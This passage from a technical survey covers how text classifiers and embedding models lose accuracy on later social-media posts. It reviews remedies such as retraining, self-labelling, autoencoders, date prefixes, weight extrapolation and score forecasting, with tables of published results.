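| Voyage-4-nano | 0.441 | 0.426 | 0.399 | 0.396 |

The ranking score fell for 11 of the 13 embedding models. The average drop across all 13 was 0.02, compared with 0.04 for BM25. Recall rose for seven embedding models and fell for five, never by more than 0.01. Larger models scored higher but did not consistently lose less. The order of the models by recall was almost the same in both years, with a Kendall correlation of 0.98.

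Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, warn that changes in language and facts can silently degrade embedding-based search. Kuissi and colleagues measured only small losses over one year, but their test was mild because the questions stayed the same and only the documents changed. Some of the fall in ranking scores may reflect the reorganised documents rather than outdated models. The test also had no classifier head, so it had no labelled training set to go out of date, and an outdated training set is the main source of loss in the Twitter studies.

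Large language models' scores also vary with the year of the text. Thomas and colleagues split two benchmarks by the year of the source text and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026. Both models did worse at predicting citations in newer scientific papers and better at answering questions about newer news articles.

Neither Kuissi and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues tested whether a classifier built on a 2025 or 2026 embedding model keeps its accuracy on later social-media posts. Ushio and Camacho-Collados came closer by comparing encoders on tweets, but those encoders are several years old. We therefore can't assume that a current model solves the problem, or that it loses as much accuracy as GPT-2 did.

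### New encoders on old benchmarks

Running current models on the existing collections of tweets to fill this gap would give misleading results, because a model from 2026 has probably trained on text from every year in those collections. That text may include news about the people in the test tweets, later discussions of the same events, or the tweets themselves.

In some cases the pretraining text may even contain the labels. Loureiro and colleagues suspect this happened with the irony task in TweetEval, a set of seven tweet classification tasks. The task's labels come from the hashtag #irony, which people added to their own tweets in 2014 and 2015. BERTweet was the only encoder they compared that was pretrained on tweets from those years. If its pretraining data included the original tweets, it could have learned which ones had the hashtag.

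| Encoder | Irony | Average of the other six tasks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 82.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| TimeLM, tweets up to 2019 | 48.0 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| TimeLM, tweets up to 2021 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 66.2 |

BERTweet has the best overall average only because of its score on irony detection. The suspected leak is unconfirmed, and BERTweet also trained on far more tweets, but its lead on irony is much larger than any lead it has on the other six tasks. Results on those six also show no sign that training on two more years of tweets made the TimeLM better at classifying old ones.

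Lazaridou and colleagues point out that the same risk affects large language models. Several of the tests used on GPT-3 dated from 2014 to 2017, while the web text it was trained on covered 2016 to 2019. Developers can remove exact copies of test texts from the training data, but other people's accounts of the same events remain.

Agarwal and Nenkova are less worried about overlap. GloVe's and ELMo's pretraining text ended before most of the tweets in their study were written, yet neither encoder deteriorated significantly. BERT and RoBERTa deteriorated on newspaper sections even though their pretraining text covered the same years. Overlap therefore does not determine whether a classifier deteriorates, but how much it raises the scores remains unclear because the encoders also differ in size and design. To measure this, Agarwal and Nenkova recommend pretraining one model on text from different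 periods. Thomas and colleagues have since done this for language modelling, but not for classifying posts.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing an encoder only on posts written after its pretraining text ends. If the supplier does not publish that date, the model's release date is a safe substitute, as long as the supplier does not update the model under the same name. To compare several encoders, the developer would train a head for each one on the same old labels and test them all on posts written after the newest encoder's release. The developer would then train a second head for each encoder on labels from the test period to measure that encoder's regret.

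## What recovers accuracy on later posts

Depending on the method, recovering accuracy requires new labels, unlabelled new posts, only the posts' dates, or only the old models. New labels help most reliably but cost the most.

### Retraining on new labels

A developer who can label only a fixed number of posts can choose them from many years or only from the latest. Thomas and colleagues compared the two approaches on a cybersecurity task, in which a model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the type of weakness that caused it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on equal numbers of descriptions from either all earlier years or only the most recent one, then tested it on descriptions from the following year. Training on the most recent year gave higher accuracy in all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels, by an average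 of 2.63 points.

Besides buying new labels, a developer can keep the old ones at no cost, and they can help. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained the small version of T5 to classify politicians' tweets by party. A model trained on all years from 2015 to 2020 had an average macro-F1 of 78.5 across those years, compared with 71.0 for the best model trained on a single year. One model can therefore classify tweets from several years even as party language changes. The pooled model had about six times as many tweets and had labels from every test year, so its score does not show how accurate it would be on tweets from 2021.

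Training on past years in order, with the newest last, can also improve accuracy on later data. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a model trained on all past years at once with one trained on each year in turn, starting from the previous year's weights. On news headlines, the model trained year by year had an average accuracy of 70.6% over the next three years, against 69.4% for the model trained on all years at once. On the titles of scientific papers, it averaged 47.3% over the next six years, against 42.8%.

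When Nylund and colleagues trained a model on the politicians' tweets in date order, its score on each year's tweets peaked when training reached the end of that year, then gradually fell. This drop on older posts hardly matters to a company that only classifies new ones, but it does matter to a researcher labelling an archive.

Replacing only part of an outdated model may not be enough to recover its accuracy. Nylund and colleagues took a T5 model trained on 2015 tweets, which scored 59.0 on tweets from 2020, and replaced some of its weights with those of a model trained on 2020 tweets. Replacing the token vectors left the score at 59.0, perhaps because fine-tuning changes them very little. Replacing the attention layers, which mix information between tokens, raised it to only 61.0. Replacing everything except the token vectors raised it to 79.9, almost the same as the complete 2020 model's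 score.

A developer can also save money by choosing which new posts to label, a method called active learning. For example, annotators might label only the posts the current classifier is least certain about. In malware detection, *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) found that labelling a chosen 10% of each new batch worked nearly as well as labelling all of it. Malware is not text, so the saving may differ for posts. Because the chosen posts are not a random sample, the developer needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

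New labels age before the model trained on them is in use. As *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model stays in service while the new one is trained and deployed. If annotation, training and deployment together take three months, and a company replaces its classifier once a year, the newest labels are three months old when the classifier is deployed and fifteen months old when it is replaced.

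### Self-labelling

Self-labelling uses an existing model in place of annotators. Agarwal and Nenkova followed these steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the old posts, which have human labels.
2. Use this model to predict labels for new, unlabelled posts.
3. Combine the old posts and their human labels with the new posts and their predicted labels.
4. Fine-tune a second model on the combined set, using only old posts with human labels for validation.

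A second model trained on the old model's predictions can learn something new when posts contain more than one clue. In "griezmann scores again", the old model may recognise from the context that "griezmann" is a person. The second model can then learn the name itself and recognise it in a post without that context.

The table gives the average gain in F1 over a model trained on the oldest labels. All the gains are statistically significant.

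| Task | Encoder | New human labels | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | BERT | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Names in tweets | RoBERTa | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | BERT | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Newspaper section of an article | BERT | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Newspaper section of an article | RoBERTa | 5.8 | 1.0 |

For recognising names in tweets, self-labelling did better than new human labels, but it also used more data. The model with new human labels trained on only 1,600 tweets, while the self-labelling model trained on 1,600 old tweets with human labels and 2,000 new self-labelled ones. The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation, because with BERT, self-labelling needed only a quarter of the new tweets to do better than the new human labels. Self-labelling did not beat old and new human labels combined, and adding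 self-labelled tweets from all the years in between brought no further gain.

The result may not hold for other collections of tweets. Ninalga notes that Ushio, Neves and colleagues (2022) found self-labelling less effective for recognising names than training on labels from the later period. For newspaper sections, where old labels reduced accuracy most, self-labelling recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy that new labels did.

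### Adding an autoencoder

*Time Will Change Things* (Zhang and Li, 2022) combined self-labelling with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress a post's word counts into a short vector and reconstruct the counts from it. Because the vector is short, posts that use similar words get similar vectors, which roughly indicate topic. The autoencoder needs no labels, so it can train on old and new posts together and connect new words to familiar topics. The classifier receives the short vector alongside the post's ordinary embedding.

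In the full method, the autoencoder and the classifier train together on one loss:

total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × autoencoder loss

The classification loss uses both human and predicted labels. Zhang and Li tested the method on four Twitter tasks. They trained on the earliest tweets and split the rest by date into four slices, using the first three as unlabelled data and the last for testing. The table shows accuracy with BERTweet as the encoder.

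| Task | Training period, no remedy | Last slice, no remedy | Autoencoder | Self-labelling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on COVID-19 policies, 2020 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Fake news, 2006–2018 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| Hate speech, 2018–2019 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Choosing a tweet's hashtag, 2011 | 77.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 68.9 |

The combination improved accuracy in every task, by 2.0 to 4.9 points. In the tasks where accuracy had fallen, the combination recovered between about a sixth and a third of the loss. The largest gain was for fake news, where accuracy had not fallen, so the method does more than recover accuracy lost over time. The two-point gains for stance and hate speech are less certain because each of those test slices has only about 1,000 tweets.

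Self-labelling can also make a classifier worse on older posts. In the hashtag task, it lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 64.6% on tweets from the training period. Zhang and Li took their unlabelled tweets from the same collections as the test tweets. A developer without such a collection would first have to find new posts relevant to the task.

### When predicted labels reinforce old errors

Zhang and Li separated the hate-speech tweets that the old model had labelled correctly from those it had mislabelled. Training on only the mislabelled tweets gave lower accuracy than using no new tweets, but training on both groups was only slightly worse than training on just the correctly labelled ones. Self-labelling can therefore still work despite some errors, provided correct labels sufficiently outnumber them.

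Training a second model on the old model's labels is most dangerous when the link between text and label has changed. If a slogan has passed from one party to the other, the old model will confidently assign tweets with the slogan to the wrong party, and training on those labels may strengthen the outdated association in the second model. Other words in the tweet can sometimes prevent this. Among the COVID-19 tweets that mentioned Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease expert, the share supporting him rose from 56% in the training period to 89% in the second slice. Zhang and Li's combined method became better at recognising this support. They suggest that it learned from tweets that also criticised Donald Trump, but their evidence is a few examples.

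A change in label proportions causes a subtler error. In the earlier worked example, label 1 rises from a third of posts to two thirds while the threshold stays the same. The old model then gives label 1 to

⅔ × 0.743 + ⅓ × 0.089 = 52%

of the new posts. These predictions reveal the direction of the change but understate it, and a second model trained on them would learn the wrong proportions. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026), which adapts a detector of fake-news videos without new labels, warns that most such methods work well only while the proportions stay stable.

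When a model labels its own training posts, developers often keep only its most confident predictions. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) ran several rounds of this self-labelling with a BERTweet classifier. Accuracy was highest in the second round, when 192 posts with a confidence of at least 0.94 had been added to 3,467 human-labelled posts. It fell slightly in later rounds, probably because errors spread. Self-labelling still clearly beat two methods that used large language models to label posts.

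A confidence threshold removes posts near the classifier's decision boundary, where many errors occur, but it keeps posts that the model mislabels with high confidence, such as those using a slogan that the opposing side has since adopted. A developer can check for such errors by having annotators label a few hundred of the confident predictions before using the rest.

### Date prefixes

A classifier can also receive the date as part of the text. In the LongEval sentiment task, Ninalga put the year in front of every tweet, as in "year: 2018 text: I really do enjoy being single". The model can then learn to associate the same words with different labels in different years.

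Changing the prefix from 2018 to 2023 lowered the model's positive score for this tweet from 0.510 to 0.495. This small drop changed the label from positive to negative because it crossed the 0.5 threshold. The model had no labelled tweets from 2023, so it could not have learned how that year related to sentiment.

Ninalga combined the prefixes with self-labelling. While the first model labelled new tweets, the program replaced their years with random ones from 2013 to 2021. A second model trained on these predictions and then on the original human labels. The table gives macro-F1 for versions with and without the random years.

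| Training | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 72.7 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Self-labelling, true years | 72.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Self-labelling, true years, then human labels | 73.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Self-labelling, random years | 72.8 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Self-labelling, random years, then human labels | 72.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The full method did best on the 2018 tweets by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Self-labelling with the true years scored highest on the 2021 tweets. Further training on the old human labels lowered that score by 1.9 points, perhaps because it pulled the model back towards the earlier period. The experiment tested random years but not the prefixes themselves, so it cannot show how much a date prefix helps on its own.

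### Extrapolating model weights

If a model's weights change steadily from year to year, it might be possible to estimate next year's weights in advance. Nylund and colleagues explored this idea with what they call time vectors. Write θ₀ for the weights of a pretrained model and θₜ for its weights after fine-tuning on year t. The time vector is the difference:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

Time vectors from nearby years were more similar than those from distant years. Nylund and colleagues first used time vectors to fill gaps in labelled data. They trained their largest T5 model on politicians' tweets from 2015 and, separately, from 2020, then averaged the two time vectors. On tweets from the years in between, the resulting model had a macro-F1 of 77.7, compared with 68.9 and 69.7 for the two single-year models. A model trained on labels from the test year scored 83.4. The method is useful for an archive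 in which some years are unlabelled, but it requires labels from after the test period.

To reach later years, they combined a classifier trained on year j with language models trained on unlabelled text from years j and k:

τₖ ≈ α₁τⱼ + (α₂τₖᴸᴹ − α₃τⱼᴸᴹ)

The part in brackets represents how general language changed between the two years, and adding it is meant to update the old classifier. The largest gains were on posts written several years after the labeled ones, and only for the larger models. The small T5 did not improve on the party task, and the next larger T5 got worse on tweets from 2016 and 2017 but improved on those from 2019 and 2020.

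The method needs text from the target year, so these results are not forecasts. Nylund and colleagues also tried many values of the three α coefficients for each year and reported the best score. Choosing the values this way requires labels from that year. Changing α₁ alone also improved some scores. Because that adds no information about the future, part of the gain may come from rescaling the weights rather than updating them.

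Madaan and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the methods had only models from past years. They compared the latest model with three alternatives:

- **Averaging** takes the mean of all past models' weights.
- **Downscaling** multiplies the latest weights by a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to make the model less confident.
- **Taylor extrapolation** continues in the direction of the latest change, with θ(next) ≈ θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) for yearly models.

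To choose α without using later data, they went back one time period and found the value that would have worked best for the current one. They tested the methods on news headlines, scientific titles, satellite images and yearbook photographs. The table gives accuracy on the two text classification tasks, averaged over the next three years for headlines and the next six for titles.

| Method | News headlines | Scientific titles |
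|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 70.6 | 47.3 |
| Averaging | 68.8 | 41.1 |
| Downscaling | 70.6 | 47.3 |
| Taylor extrapolation | 66.3 | 40.7 |

No method consistently beat the latest model. Downscaling slightly improved predictions of news text but made no difference to these two tasks. Extrapolation remained unreliable for news summaries even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose α. The best α was often negative, which means moving in the opposite direction to the latest change.

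Extrapolating weights to later years is difficult partly because very different sets of weights can produce the same predictions, so the difference between two years' weights may reflect chance differences in training as well as changes in the data. Training each year's model from the previous one kept the weights closer together and improved the results, but not enough. Extrapolation worked well in an artificial example with a linear model, where only one set of weights fits.

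A classifier head on a frozen encoder is close to this linear case, so extrapolating only the head might work better than extrapolating a whole network, but Madaan and colleagues did not test this. The weights in the artificial example also changed along a smooth curve, and an election or a pandemic is unlikely to change a classifier's ideal weights so smoothly.

### Forecasting scores and choosing a model

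Forecasting how accurate a model will be is easier than forecasting its weights. Thomas and colleagues scored 19 versions of openly available language models on 12 dated datasets, including patents, court cases and biomedical papers. They then tried to predict each model's next score from its earlier ones. The simplest forecasts were the average of all past scores, which resembles an ordinary benchmark result, and the latest score alone. Exponential smoothing lies between the two:

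sₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the latest score and sₜ is the forecast for the next period, which gives less weight to older scores. Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series. The table shows the average size of the error in points.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
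| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

For yearly scores, using the latest score cut the error by about a third, and Chronos-2 did little better. For monthly scores, smoothing helped more, probably because a single month is noisier. The latest score was also the best single guide for the two GPT-5.6 models, whose scores fell over time on scientific citations and rose on news questions. Recent tests can therefore help developers who do not know whether accuracy will rise or fall.

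Old scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In classifying scientific titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average score from earlier years in all 11 test years, but a Qwen3 model was best in 10 of them. Across the datasets, yearly forecasts based on recent scores roughly halved the number of choices that were more than two points worse than the best model.

The latest month was a worse basis for choosing a model than the long-term average, even though it predicted scores better. Thomas and colleagues explain this by dividing each forecast error into two parts:

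error = average error of all models + the model's own deviation

An unusually hard month lowers every model's score, so predicting that drop reduces a forecast's error but doesn't help rank the models. When Thomas and colleagues removed the changes shared by all models, the advantage of forecasting from the latest month's score rather than the long-term average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Forecasts from Chronos-2 kept a 23.3% advantage and led to better model choices.

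None of the 12 datasets consists of social-media posts, but Thomas and colleagues separately tested whether two Gemma 3 models could tell true from fake Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019, using the posts' titles and images. Recent scores again predicted later scores better than old ones did. However, the test used equal numbers of true and fake posts, and both models improved over time, so it does not cover a classifier whose labels are going out of date.

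Recent scores may be a better guide to which model to use than to how accurate it will be. For a RoBERTa model trained on 2014 labels to find names in tweets, forecasting each year's F1 from the previous year's gives an average error of 3.4 points, while using the average of all earlier years gives 3.0. Neither method predicts the ten-point jump in 2019, but all the models shared it. Of the four models tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets, the one trained on 2016 labels was best in both years.

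Sudden events make frequent monitoring worthwhile. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) found that sentiment models' accuracy on social-media posts fell by up to 23.4% at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic and 15.6% in the week of the 2020 American election. The models' average confidence fell by at most 13.1% and 7.7%, respectively. Developers can track confidence every day because measuring it requires no labels, but here it understated the loss of accuracy.

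To measure accuracy, the developer needs labels for a random sample of new posts. With 500 labeled posts a month and an accuracy of about 80%, a fall of five points from one month to the next would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. After recording the month's score, the developer can add the same posts to the training set for the next model.
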